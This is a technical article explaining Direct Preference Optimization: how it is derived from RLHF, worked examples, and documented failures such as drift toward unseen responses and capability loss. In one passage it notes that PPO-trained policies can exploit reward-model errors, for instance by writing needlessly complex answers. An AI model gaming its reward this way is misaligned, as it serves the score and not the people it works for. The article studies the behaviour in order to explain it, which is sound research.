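# Known failure modes of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO): drift to unseen responses, the gap to online training, and capability loss

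## How DPO trains a language model from preferences

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the usual way to train on such judgements. RLHF requires a second model to score responses and a training loop in which the language model keeps writing new responses to be scored. DPO needs neither, because it minimises a single loss function over a fixed list of comparisons. Its core code is about four lines long.

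When DPO appeared in May 2023, many groups were struggling to build open versions of the RLHF pipeline, Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training. People needed until the autumn to find data and settings that made DPO work, and then models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 set off a wave of research. DPO is still used, including in the 2025 models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3. But Lambert thinks it produces a solid model rather than the best one, and that most labs have the engineers to use a method that can produce a better one. Researchers disagree about what limits DPO. Some blame the loss function, some blame the responses it trains on, and others think RLHF has the same limits. Much of that disagreement depends on details of the derivation, so this section goes through it slowly.

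### Policies, preference pairs and rewards

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The model thus defines a probability distribution over all possible responses to a prompt. Reinforcement learning researchers call this distribution a policy and write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability of response $y$ given prompt $x$. These probabilities are tiny, so researchers work with their natural logarithms. A log-probability of −40 corresponds to a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, and a change of 1 (one nat) multiplies or divides the probability by about 2.7.

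Before preference training, developers usually train the pretrained model to imitate example responses, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They then freeze a copy of the fine-tuned model as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and later training measures every change in probability against it.

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one labelled chosen ($y_c$) and the other rejected ($y_r$). In the original recipe, the SFT model writes both responses and a person picks the better one. Developers often instead reuse public datasets whose responses came from some other model, and Lambert reports that a strong language model now supplies most of the labels. The label records only which response was judged better, not how much better it was or whether either response was good.

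To get from wins and losses to something a model can optimise, both RLHF and DPO rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the difference between their scores:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

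Equal scores give even odds, a lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of these predictions, and the DPO derivation depends on this. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) points out that this idealised model implies that preferences are transitive, whereas people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A because different qualities decide each comparison.

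A reward model is a network that estimates these scores. It is typically the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over the preference pairs, and this loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one.

### The RLHF objective

RLHF then trains the policy to write responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

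$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}$ stands for an average over responses that the policy generates. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that the reference model would rarely generate. The objective subtracts a penalty of β units of reward for each nat of divergence. Without this penalty, training could push the policy toward text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where high scores are unreliable, or toward a single high-scoring answer to each prompt.

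Developers use reinforcement learning because a response consists of discrete choices, which gradients cannot pass through. The standard algorithm has been proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO raises the probability of responses that scored better than expected and lowers that of the rest. It clips each update to limit how much a single batch can change the policy. Another network, the critic, estimates the expected score. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) says that newer algorithms omit the critic because of the memory and computation it requires. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the best known of these, samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average. The most important feature of PPO and GRPO for the comparison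 with DPO is that both learn from text the policy has just written.

### From the objective to the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues began with the same objective and worked out what its best possible policy looks like on paper. Put the definition of the KL divergence into the objective, divide by −β, and the maximisation becomes a minimisation:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right] = \min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

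The right-hand side would be a KL divergence if its denominator were a probability distribution. It is not one, because its values do not add up to 1 across all responses. Dividing by their sum, the normalising constant $Z(x)$, repairs this and gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

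The quantity to minimise is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

The optimal policy is the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward, and a smaller β makes the scaling stronger. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 1. The optimal policy makes the higher-reward response 2.7 times as likely as the other when β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when β = 0.1.

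The formula is no use as it stands, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could possibly write. But it also runs in the other direction. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The reward of a response is thus recoverable from the optimal policy, apart from a term that is the same for all responses to the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences in reward, so when the two rewards of a pair enter it, one minus the other, the $\beta \log Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is a prediction about preferences that contains only policy and reference probabilities, all of which are easy to compute. Replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, fit the prediction to the labels exactly as one would fit a reward model, and the result is the DPO loss for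 one pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(u(y_c) - u(y_r)\big), \qquad u(y) = \beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The terms $u(y_c)$ and $u(y_r)$ are implicit rewards. A response's implicit reward is β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. The margin is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, so the loss is $-\log\sigma(\text{margin})$.

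Each gradient step pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down, with the same weight on both, $\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})$. This weight is large when the policy ranks the pair the wrong way round and close to zero when it already ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues considered this weighting essential. An older loss that also raises chosen responses and lowers rejected ones, but without the weighting, produced summaries of forum posts that broke down into one word repeated over and over.

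β has a slightly odd position in all this. In RLHF it multiplies a penalty that the algorithm computes from fresh samples throughout training. DPO computes no such penalty, and β survives only as a scaling factor inside the loss. A large β still keeps the policy near the reference model and a small one still frees it, but by an indirect route: at β = 0.5 the policy has to open a gap of 2 nats between the two log-ratios to gain one unit of margin, and at β = 0.1 it has to open a gap of 10. The original experiments used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

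### One pair, worked through

In an invented example with β = 0.1, the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected response −42. After training, these log-probabilities are −45 and −60.

| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference model | −40 | −42 |
| Log-probability after training | −45 | −60 |
| Change, in nats | −5 | −18 |
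| Implicit reward (0.1 × change) | −0.5 | −1.8 |

At the start, the policy is the reference model, so both implicit rewards and the margin between them are zero, and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.693. After training, the margin is −0.5 − (−1.8) = 1.3 and the loss has fallen to 0.241, so training on this pair has gone well by the measure that DPO optimises. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the predicted probability that a labeller would pick the chosen response has risen from 50% to 79%.

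Yet the chosen response has lost 5 nats, which makes it about 150 times less likely than before. The rejected response became about 66 million times less likely, and the loss depends only on the difference between the two. If the chosen response had risen to −38 and the rejected one had fallen to −53, the margin and the loss would be the same. The chosen response can fall despite the upward push on it because both pushes act on the same network, and the downward push can also lower the probability of similar text. Researchers call this fall likelihood displacement. Probabilities over all responses must sum to 1, so the probability taken from this pair has gone to other responses, none of which appear in the pair's loss.

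The pair also shows that DPO has no natural stopping point. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches zero. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, traced a weakness to this. If the data show one response always beating another, as they must when a pair has a single label, the lowest possible loss requires an infinite margin, and the rejected response's probability goes to zero whatever the value of β. A true preference of 80% can easily look like 100% in a small sample. Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared one that has a target:

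$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

With β = 0.1, the target is a gap of 5 nats, or a margin of 0.5. The trained pair above overshoots this with a gap of 13, so its IPO loss rises from 25 before training to 64. However, IPO still measures only a difference. Log-probabilities of −45 for the chosen response and −52 for the rejected one would meet its target exactly, even though the chosen response would again be about 150 times less likely than it was before training.

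### Where the responses come from

The DPO loss can be applied to responses from any source, so developers can use old data or new. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the options with one number, $s$, the number of training steps between updates of the model that generates the responses. In offline training, the original design of DPO, that model never updates ($s = \infty$), and every response exists before training begins. In online training ($s = 1$), the current policy writes new responses at every step, as in PPO and GRPO. Semi-online training lies in between, and in the paper's experiments the generating model was updated every 5, 10 or 100 steps. Iterative DPO is a coarser version of the same idea. It trains on a whole dataset, uses the resulting model to write a new dataset, and trains again.

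Online DPO loses some of the simplicity that made DPO attractive, because a person or an automated system has to label the new responses. For open-ended requests, Lanchantin and colleagues used a reward model to score several responses to each prompt, then took the highest-scoring as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. For mathematics, they used a program to check the final answers and paired a random correct solution with a random incorrect one. They skipped prompts on which the model got everything right or everything wrong, since these yielded no pair.

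On-policy data are responses written by the model in training, or by one very close to it. Offline training can also use on-policy data. If the SFT model wrote the preference pairs, offline DPO starts on-policy, but the data become less so as the policy changes and the dataset doesn't. If other models wrote the pairs, the data may be off-policy from the first step. Coverage is how well the preference data represent the responses that a policy might produce. Online training can improve its coverage as it goes because it collects labels for the policy's new responses, while offline training is limited to the coverage of its original dataset.

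### The documented failures

DPO can make a model more likely to write responses that appear nowhere in the preference data, because the loss gives no direct signal about these out-of-distribution responses.

DPO on a fixed dataset often produces a worse model than training on responses the model has just generated, whether that online training uses DPO itself or a reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO or GRPO.

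DPO can weaken abilities that a model had before training. This loss, called the alignment tax, can occur even while the model's responses improve by the standard of the preference data.

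## The view that DPO is equivalent to reinforcement learning from human feedback

Rafailov and colleagues presented DPO as an exact solution to the RLHF problem. If they are right, the two methods lead to the same policy, and any failure of DPO must come either from the objective that both methods share or from data and models that violate the proof's assumptions.

### The argument

The DPO loss is derived by writing the reward as β times a log-ratio of probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues proved that this form does not limit which rewards DPO can learn, so fitting an implicit reward is as general as fitting a separate reward model. Subtracting $\beta \log Z(x)$ from any reward function changes the reward by the same amount for every response to a prompt, so the new function predicts the same preferences and has the same optimal policy. By the formula for the optimal policy, the new function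 is exactly $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which has the form DPO requires.

The two methods also share an optimum. Suppose labellers compare the same two responses many times and pick the first in a share $p$ of cases. The DPO loss, averaged over these labels, is lowest when the margin equals $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is the true difference in reward under the Bradley-Terry model. If enough comparisons link all the responses to a prompt, they fix every implicit reward up to a shared constant, and the constant is fixed because the probabilities must sum to 1. The only policy that meets these conditions is $\pi^*$, the optimum of the RLHF objective.

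Once the implicit reward fits the data, no reinforcement learning step is needed. Developers can drop the reward model, the critic and the sampling. They also avoid a source of instability in PPO, whose gradients vary greatly from batch to batch unless the critic learns good estimates, which is hard.

DPO does save compute. *GAW-PO* (2026), a study of a DPO variant, reports about 40 GPU-hours for one full training run of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on about 209,000 preference pairs.

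### The original experiments

Experiments in 2023 seemed to support the argument. The cleanest test used film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward, so Rafailov and colleagues could measure how much reward each method achieved at a given KL divergence from the reference model. Across 22 training runs, DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO had access to the classifier itself.

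For summaries of Reddit posts there was no true reward to measure, so GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with human-written ones. DPO's won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO's won 57%. When human judges compared the two models' summaries directly, they chose DPO's 58% of the time. The same models then summarised news articles without further training. DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 36% of the time, and PPO's did so 26% of the time. In dialogue, DPO did about as well as generating 128 responses and keeping the one a reward model scored highest. There was no good PPO model to compare it with, since the public one tested did no better than its base model.

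Equivalent methods should perform equally well, however, and DPO outperformed PPO. If the two methods share an optimum, PPO must have fallen short of it, either because PPO is hard to run or because these runs were not very good. The models had at most 6 billion parameters, and Rafailov and colleagues left open how DPO behaves on unfamiliar inputs and whether it over-optimises.

### DPO in current models

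Developers of open models often combine DPO with reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a DPO stage after SFT, on pairs whose rejected responses are deliberately worse. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of whether one can detect a model's training data, follows the same recipe and trains the DPO model further with GRPO. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) used DPO as the last of three stages. It applied the Olmo 3 preference data unchanged to a model with a different architecture, so none of the responses came from the model being trained. The Arabic-centred *Jais 2* (2026) used more than 200,000 pairs, built from public preference collections and expanded with responses from the model itself.

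Other developers put DPO after reinforcement learning and have the model write its own training responses. *Ministral 3* (2026) ends with online DPO, in which developers remove the reasoning from the policy's new responses and a reward model scores what remains. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar stage in which the reward model gives the probability that one response beats the other. The loss weights both orderings of the pair by their probabilities, so a 55% preference changes the policy very little. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), from the Swiss AI Initiative, DPO is the fourth of five stages and follows reinforcement learning. The 70-billion-parameter model went through offline DPO and then online DPO, and the developers discarded the responses that came with their preference datasets.

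These recipes show that DPO is useful, but they also give some reason to doubt that it is equivalent to RLHF. Online DPO brings back the sampling and, usually, the reward model that offline DPO omits. If offline DPO reliably reached the RLHF optimum, developers should gain little from this extra work. However, a developer's choice of recipe is much weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

### What the equivalence assumes

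The equivalence proof requires data that cover all the responses. If a response appears in no comparison, the loss does not determine its implicit reward, so many different policies can minimise the loss equally well. This is the basis of a theorem that DPO admits more solutions than PPO.

The equivalence also requires enough labels for each pair to estimate the share $p$. Most real datasets have only one label per pair, so the ideal margin is infinite. DPO then depends on conflicting labels for similar pairs, or on early stopping, to limit the margins.

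The equivalence also requires that the policy be able to represent the optimum. The proof treats the policy as a table in which training can set the probability of each response separately. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ responses of 100 tokens, and a model with a few billion parameters cannot set all their probabilities independently.

RLHF also depends on coverage and sample size, because its reward model learns from the same preference pairs as DPO. But according to a recent result, the two methods differ when capacity is limited.

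### When the policy cannot represent the optimum

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) proved in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that when no setting of the network's parameters reproduces the true reward, DPO finds the closest implicit reward the network can express. The measure of closeness depends on how often each pair of responses occurs in the data. Two datasets labelled by the same people can therefore lead to different policies because they compare different pairs more often.

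Their smallest example has one prompt, three responses and a single adjustable parameter, θ. The true rewards of responses A, B and C are 1, 2 and 0, so B is the best. The policy gives them the probabilities

$$\pi_\theta = \frac{1}{1+e^{\theta}+e^{-\theta}}\,\big(e^{\theta},\; e^{-\theta},\; 1\big)$$

The reference model has θ = 0, which makes all three equally likely. Raising θ makes A more likely and B less likely, and lowering it does the reverse. To match the rewards, both A and B would have to become more likely than C, which no value of θ can achieve.

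| Pair | True difference in reward | Difference in implicit reward | Value of βθ that fits this pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over C | 1 | βθ | 1 |
| B over C | 2 | −βθ | −2 |
| A over B | −1 | 2βθ | −0.5 |

The three comparisons pull θ in different directions, and DPO settles on a compromise that depends on their frequencies. If most of the data compare A with C, θ ends up positive and B becomes less likely. With β = 1 and unlimited labels, the numbers come out like this:

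| Policy | θ | A | B | C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, 90% of comparisons A–C, 5% each of the others | 0.6 | 54% | 16% | 30% | 0.87 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each comparison | −0.4 | 21% | 48% | 31% | 1.17 |
| RLHF with a perfect reward model | −1.0 | 9% | 66% | 25% | 1.42 |

With the lopsided data, DPO makes the policy worse than it was before training, even though the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and DPO has fully minimised its loss. The reference model gives every response a one-in-three chance and the data include every pair, so poor coverage is not the cause. The best response has lost probability while a worse one has gained it, which goes beyond ordinary likelihood displacement.

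RLHF avoids this because its second stage weights each response by how often the policy generates it rather than how often the dataset compares it. If the reward model is accurate, the RLHF optimum cannot have a lower average reward than the reference model, because leaving the policy unchanged is always an option and has no KL penalty.

The proposed remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of each response in the training data. The offsets absorb the part of the true reward that the policy cannot express and so keep it from distorting the policy. A penalty restricts the offsets to patterns that would not move the policy if RLHF used them as rewards, at least for small changes around the reference model. In the example, A and B must therefore get the same offset relative to C. An offset of 1.5 together with βθ = −0.5 then reproduces all three true differences, however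 unbalanced the data are. At β = 1 this gives an average reward of 1.20, which is better than the reference model but well short of RLHF. The result matches RLHF exactly only in the limit of large β, where the policy stays close to the reference model.

Gopalan and colleagues also tested AuxDPO on language models of up to 8 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 25.4% of the exam questions in MMLU-Pro before training on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. After training, it answered 27.1% correctly with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. AuxDPO also did clearly better when they trained only the last layer or a small adapter, where limited capacity ought to matter most. They compared AuxDPO with DPO and two of its variants, but not with RLHF. The results therefore show that the offsets help, but not how much of DPO's disadvantage against RLHF comes from limited capacity.

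### When the reference model favours the rejected response

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, add another condition. They start from the optimal RLHF policy's log-ratio for a preference pair:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_c\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_r\mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)}{\beta}$$

According to Yang and colleagues, DPO and RLHF have equivalent objectives only if the RLHF-optimal policy makes every chosen response more likely than its rejected partner. This condition fails, for example, when β = 0.1, the chosen response has a reward 1 higher than the rejected one, and the rejected response is 20 nats more likely under the reference model. RLHF then shifts the log-ratio by 10 nats in favour of the chosen response, so the rejected response is still 10 nats more likely under the optimal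 policy.

When the condition fails, they argue, DPO optimises "relative advantage". It rewards the policy for favouring the chosen response more than the reference model did, even if the policy still favours the rejected one. In the example, cutting the rejected response's lead from 20 nats to 10 produces a margin of 1 and lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.313. The weight on the pair's gradient also falls by almost half, so progress slows while the policy still strongly favours the rejected response.

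This is common. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference model and β = 0.1, the condition failed for 45.5% of the pairs in a widely used dataset. The log-ratios under the reference model had a standard deviation of about 47 nats, while the average shift from the reward was only 0.2 nats. That shift looks too small. It implies a reward difference of 0.02, and under the Bradley-Terry model labellers would then choose almost at random. The reward model's scores were probably on a different scale. But even a shift of 10 nats would be small compared with a standard deviation of 47. Much of this variation may reflect length, because every additional token makes a response less likely, so a good long answer can be less likely than a bad short one.

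The theorem is less convincing than these measurements. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would also stop at a policy that still favours the rejected response by 10 nats. They consider this acceptable in RLHF because developers can see and adjust the trade-off between reward and KL penalty, whereas the DPO loss does not reveal it. Their proof that the methods diverge relies on the chosen response winning every comparison. But such one-sided labels push DPO past the RLHF optimum whichever response the reference model favours, which is the infinite-margin problem that IPO addresses. If the labels instead follow the Bradley-Terry model, the chosen response in the example wins 73% of the time, the DPO loss is lowest at a margin of exactly 1, and DPO and RLHF have the same optimum.

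So the condition does not really separate the cases where DPO matches RLHF from those where it doesn't. But it shows that a low DPO loss and a positive margin are each poor evidence that a model has come to favour the chosen responses.

Yang and colleagues also proposed a modified loss, constrained preference optimization (CPO), which requires a larger margin, especially on pairs that are unlikely under the reference model. To test how much the reference model matters, they degraded it by training it to imitate rejected responses from 20% to 40% of the dataset, then ran DPO and CPO on the rest. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, length-adjusted win rates were between 15% and 17% for DPO and between 24% and 28% for CPO. A bad reference model evidently hurts DPO. It might hurt RLHF just as much, but they did not run RLHF from the same starting point.

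### How a defender can reply

A defender of equivalence can accept the mathematics and still think the conditions hold well enough in practice. An example with one parameter for three responses and 90% of the comparisons on a single pair is very different from a network with billions of parameters and a varied dataset. When the SFT model generated the pairs and β keeps the policy close to that model, the data also cover much of what the policy is likely to generate.

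RLHF also has errors, because its reward model is another network of limited capacity that learns from the same pairs and can score unfamiliar responses incorrectly. Gopalan and colleagues compared DPO with RLHF that had a perfect reward model, which no developer has.

Theory cannot determine which errors are larger, but the defender's position can be tested. If it is right, DPO and RLHF should produce policies of similar quality from the same reference model and preference data, and any difference should shrink as the data improve and the models grow. If RLHF does clearly better even when the SFT model generated the responses in the preference data, or if DPO raises the probability of bad responses that RLHF would have suppressed, then the equivalence predicts DPO's behavior poorly.

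## The view that the DPO loss allows drift toward unseen responses

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that DPO can favour responses that RLHF suppresses, so the two are not equivalent in practice. They wanted to explain why DPO models often led the academic benchmarks when ChatGPT and Claude, the most successful chatbots of the time, were trained by reinforcement learning with a reward model. They concluded that PPO did badly in academic work largely because of how researchers ran it, while DPO has a more basic flaw. Many policies minimise the DPO loss, and some of them put most of their probability on responses that nobody compared.

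### The theorem

The theorem compares the set of all policies that RLHF can produce from a given preference dataset, if both of its stages reach their optimum, with the set of all policies that minimise the DPO loss on the same data. Xu and colleagues claim that the RLHF set is a proper subset of the DPO set. They call the RLHF policies PPO's solutions, which assumes that PPO finds the exact optimum of its objective.

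The RLHF set lies inside the DPO set because of how DPO is derived. A policy's DPO loss equals the reward-model loss of its implicit reward, so no policy can have a DPO loss below the lowest possible reward-model loss. The policy that is optimal for a best-fitting reward model reaches this minimum, because its implicit reward predicts the same preferences as the reward model.

PPO can exploit a reward model's mistakes about unfamiliar responses, for example by writing needlessly complex answers. This part of the theorem shows that every policy PPO could reach in this way also minimises the DPO loss, so DPO gains no advantage here from having no separate reward model.

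To show that the DPO set is larger, Xu and colleagues needed a policy that minimises the DPO loss and that RLHF could never produce. Their example has one prompt and three responses, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The dataset is a single pair that prefers response 1 to response 2. If the policy gives these two responses probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is

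$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

This is zero whenever $b = 0$ and $a$ is positive, however small. A policy with probabilities (0.1, 0, 0.9) therefore minimises the loss, although it gives response 3 nine times the probability of the response that labellers preferred. RLHF cannot produce this policy, because its optimum multiplies each reference probability by a factor that depends on the reward, and response 3 has a reference probability of zero.

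### A less artificial example

This example depends on a reference probability of zero, which is unrealistic because a language model gives every possible response at least a tiny probability. Suppose instead that the reference probabilities are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, with the same single pair.

| Policy (responses 1, 2, 3) | DPO loss | KL divergence from the reference model, in nats |
|---|---|---|
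| Reference model (0.495, 0.495, 0.01) | 0.693 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.70 |
| (0.98, 0, 0.02) | 0 | 0.68 |
| (0.1, 0, 0.9) | 0 | 3.89 |

The last three policies have the same DPO loss. The RLHF objective scores them differently because, at β = 0.1, it subtracts a penalty of about 0.07 from the average reward of (1, 0, 0) and 0.39 from that of (0.1, 0, 0.9).

PPO estimates this penalty from responses sampled from the policy. If the policy gives response 3 a probability of 0.9, most of the samples are response 3, and each receives a penalty of $\beta\log(0.9/0.01)$, or 0.45. Unless the reward model scores response 3 well above response 1, the next updates make response 3 less likely again. DPO draws no samples. Its loss contains only the probabilities of responses 1 and 2, and it does not change when response 3 becomes 90 times as likely.

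If the reward model gives responses 1 and 3 equal scores and response 2 a very low one, the RLHF optimum is (0.98, 0, 0.02). Of all the policies that bring the DPO loss to zero, this one is closest to the reference model. Response 3 still nearly doubles its probability, because the probability lost by response 2 is split between responses 1 and 3. Some movement toward unseen responses is normal in preference training, and the worry about DPO is that its loss doesn't limit this movement.

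A faulty reward model can still mislead PPO. No comparison involves response 3, so the reward model's score for it is a guess. From the formula for the optimal policy, RLHF ends up at (0.1, 0, 0.9) if the reward model scores response 3 above response 1 by

$$\beta\left[\log\frac{0.9}{0.01} - \log\frac{0.1}{0.495}\right] = 6.1\beta$$

At β = 0.1, this is only 0.61. A reward model makes an error of that size if it predicts that labellers would choose response 3 over response 1 in 65% of comparisons when they would be evenly split. At β = 0.5, the error would have to be five times as large.

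This calculation also undermines the claim that the DPO set is strictly larger. When the reference model gives every response some probability, any policy that minimises the DPO loss is also the RLHF optimum for its own implicit reward, which fits the data perfectly, so the two sets are the same. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) had already proved a version of this, showing that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policies if some reward function minimises the reward-model loss.

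RLHF and DPO still differ in how they select among these policies. In RLHF, the reward model's score for response 3 and the KL penalty together determine the best policy. The DPO objective does not single out one of these policies, so the outcome depends on the network and the path training takes.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, proved this for datasets of any size. They assumed that the pairs have no responses in common, that the policy has a separate parameter for each response, and that the reference model gives every response some probability. A policy then minimises the DPO loss if it gives no probability to any rejected response and some probability, however little, to every chosen one, so nearly all of its probability can go to responses outside the dataset. They consider these assumptions fairly realistic,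 since most datasets have one label per pair and models have far more parameters than there are pairs. They add that β can only slow training toward such a policy.

### Whether training reaches such a policy

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) objected in *3D-Properties* that the theorem identifies the policies that minimise the loss but does not show which one training will find or how a bad policy would emerge during optimisation.

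In the three-response example, the policy does not drift toward response 3 if it has a separate adjustable score for each response. Each gradient step raises the score of response 1, lowers that of response 2 by the same amount, and leaves that of response 3 unchanged. By the time responses 1 and 2 are 10 nats apart, the probability of response 3 has fallen from 1% to about 0.01%, and the policy is approaching (1, 0, 0). Drift can occur only if responses share parameters, so that changing the score of one also changes the scores of others. Responses in a language model share nearly all their parameters.

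Xu and colleagues tested this with small neural networks on an invented task with 8 prompts and 8 responses. Each prompt had one best response, and the preference data covered only some of the possible pairs. DPO raised the probability of several responses that the data did not cover, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also scored some uncovered responses too highly, but PPO kept their probability low and learned the best response to each prompt. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty. The test confirms that drift can happen in practice and that PPO can limit it, but the results can't be used to predict how much a model with billions of parameters would drift.

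Yan and colleagues tracked a similar toy model throughout training, with 4 prompts and 10 responses, 2 of which appeared in no preference pair. At first, DPO raised the probability of the chosen responses and lowered that of the rejected ones, as intended. Later the chosen responses also became less likely, and their probability moved to the two unseen responses. This drift was slight when the chosen and rejected responses each started at 12%, to simulate responses written by the policy itself. It was more pronounced when some of them started at 2%, to simulate responses from another source. Yan and colleagues say that the toy model, which trained for 500 epochs, exaggerates the effect compared with language models, which usually see each pair only a few times.

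Drift is hard to observe directly in language models because nobody can list all the possible responses. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) tracked the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses, which gradually fell during DPO training. It stayed high with a modified loss, so offline data cannot fully explain the fall. The paper concludes that DPO moves probability to out-of-distribution responses. This goes a little beyond what was measured, because any two long responses make up a negligible share of a model's probability. The probability they lose may go to irrelevant text, or to paraphrases of the chosen response that a labeller would like just as much.

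*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) has a theorem about how a single DPO update can raise the probability of a response outside the preference pair. In its experiments, the response that gained probability was already very likely after SFT. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports a similar result for a 410-million-parameter model trained on dialogue. Chosen and rejected responses both became less likely, and probability concentrated on outputs in which the model was already confident.

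This differs from the three-response example, in which the response that gained probability was one the reference model would write only 1% of the time. Moving probability to a response that is already likely under the reference model adds few nats of KL divergence, so a KL penalty would do less to prevent it. PPO would then depend more on the reward model to give the bad response a low score.

### Safety and dialogue

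Xu and colleagues' main experiments on language models compared DPO and PPO on safety, dialogue and programming. For safety they used SafeRLHF, a dataset of more than 30,000 expert comparisons with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They combined the labels into one preference by choosing the more helpful response if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. The base model was Llama 2 7B after SFT on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. They scored the results with models that were published with the dataset but not used in training, and measured helpfulness relative to Beaver, the chatbot released with the dataset.

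| Training | Helpfulness | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca only | −2.62 | 41.6% |
| DPO | −4.19 | 55.4% |
| DPO, after further SFT on SafeRLHF's safe responses | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 2.46 | 80.8% |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | −2.86 | 95.8% |
| Iterative DPO, one round | −3.22 | 86.7% |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | −2.96 | 99.9% |
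| PPO | 1.69 | 99.5% |
| PPO, after further SFT on SafeRLHF's safe responses | 4.47 | 99.6% |

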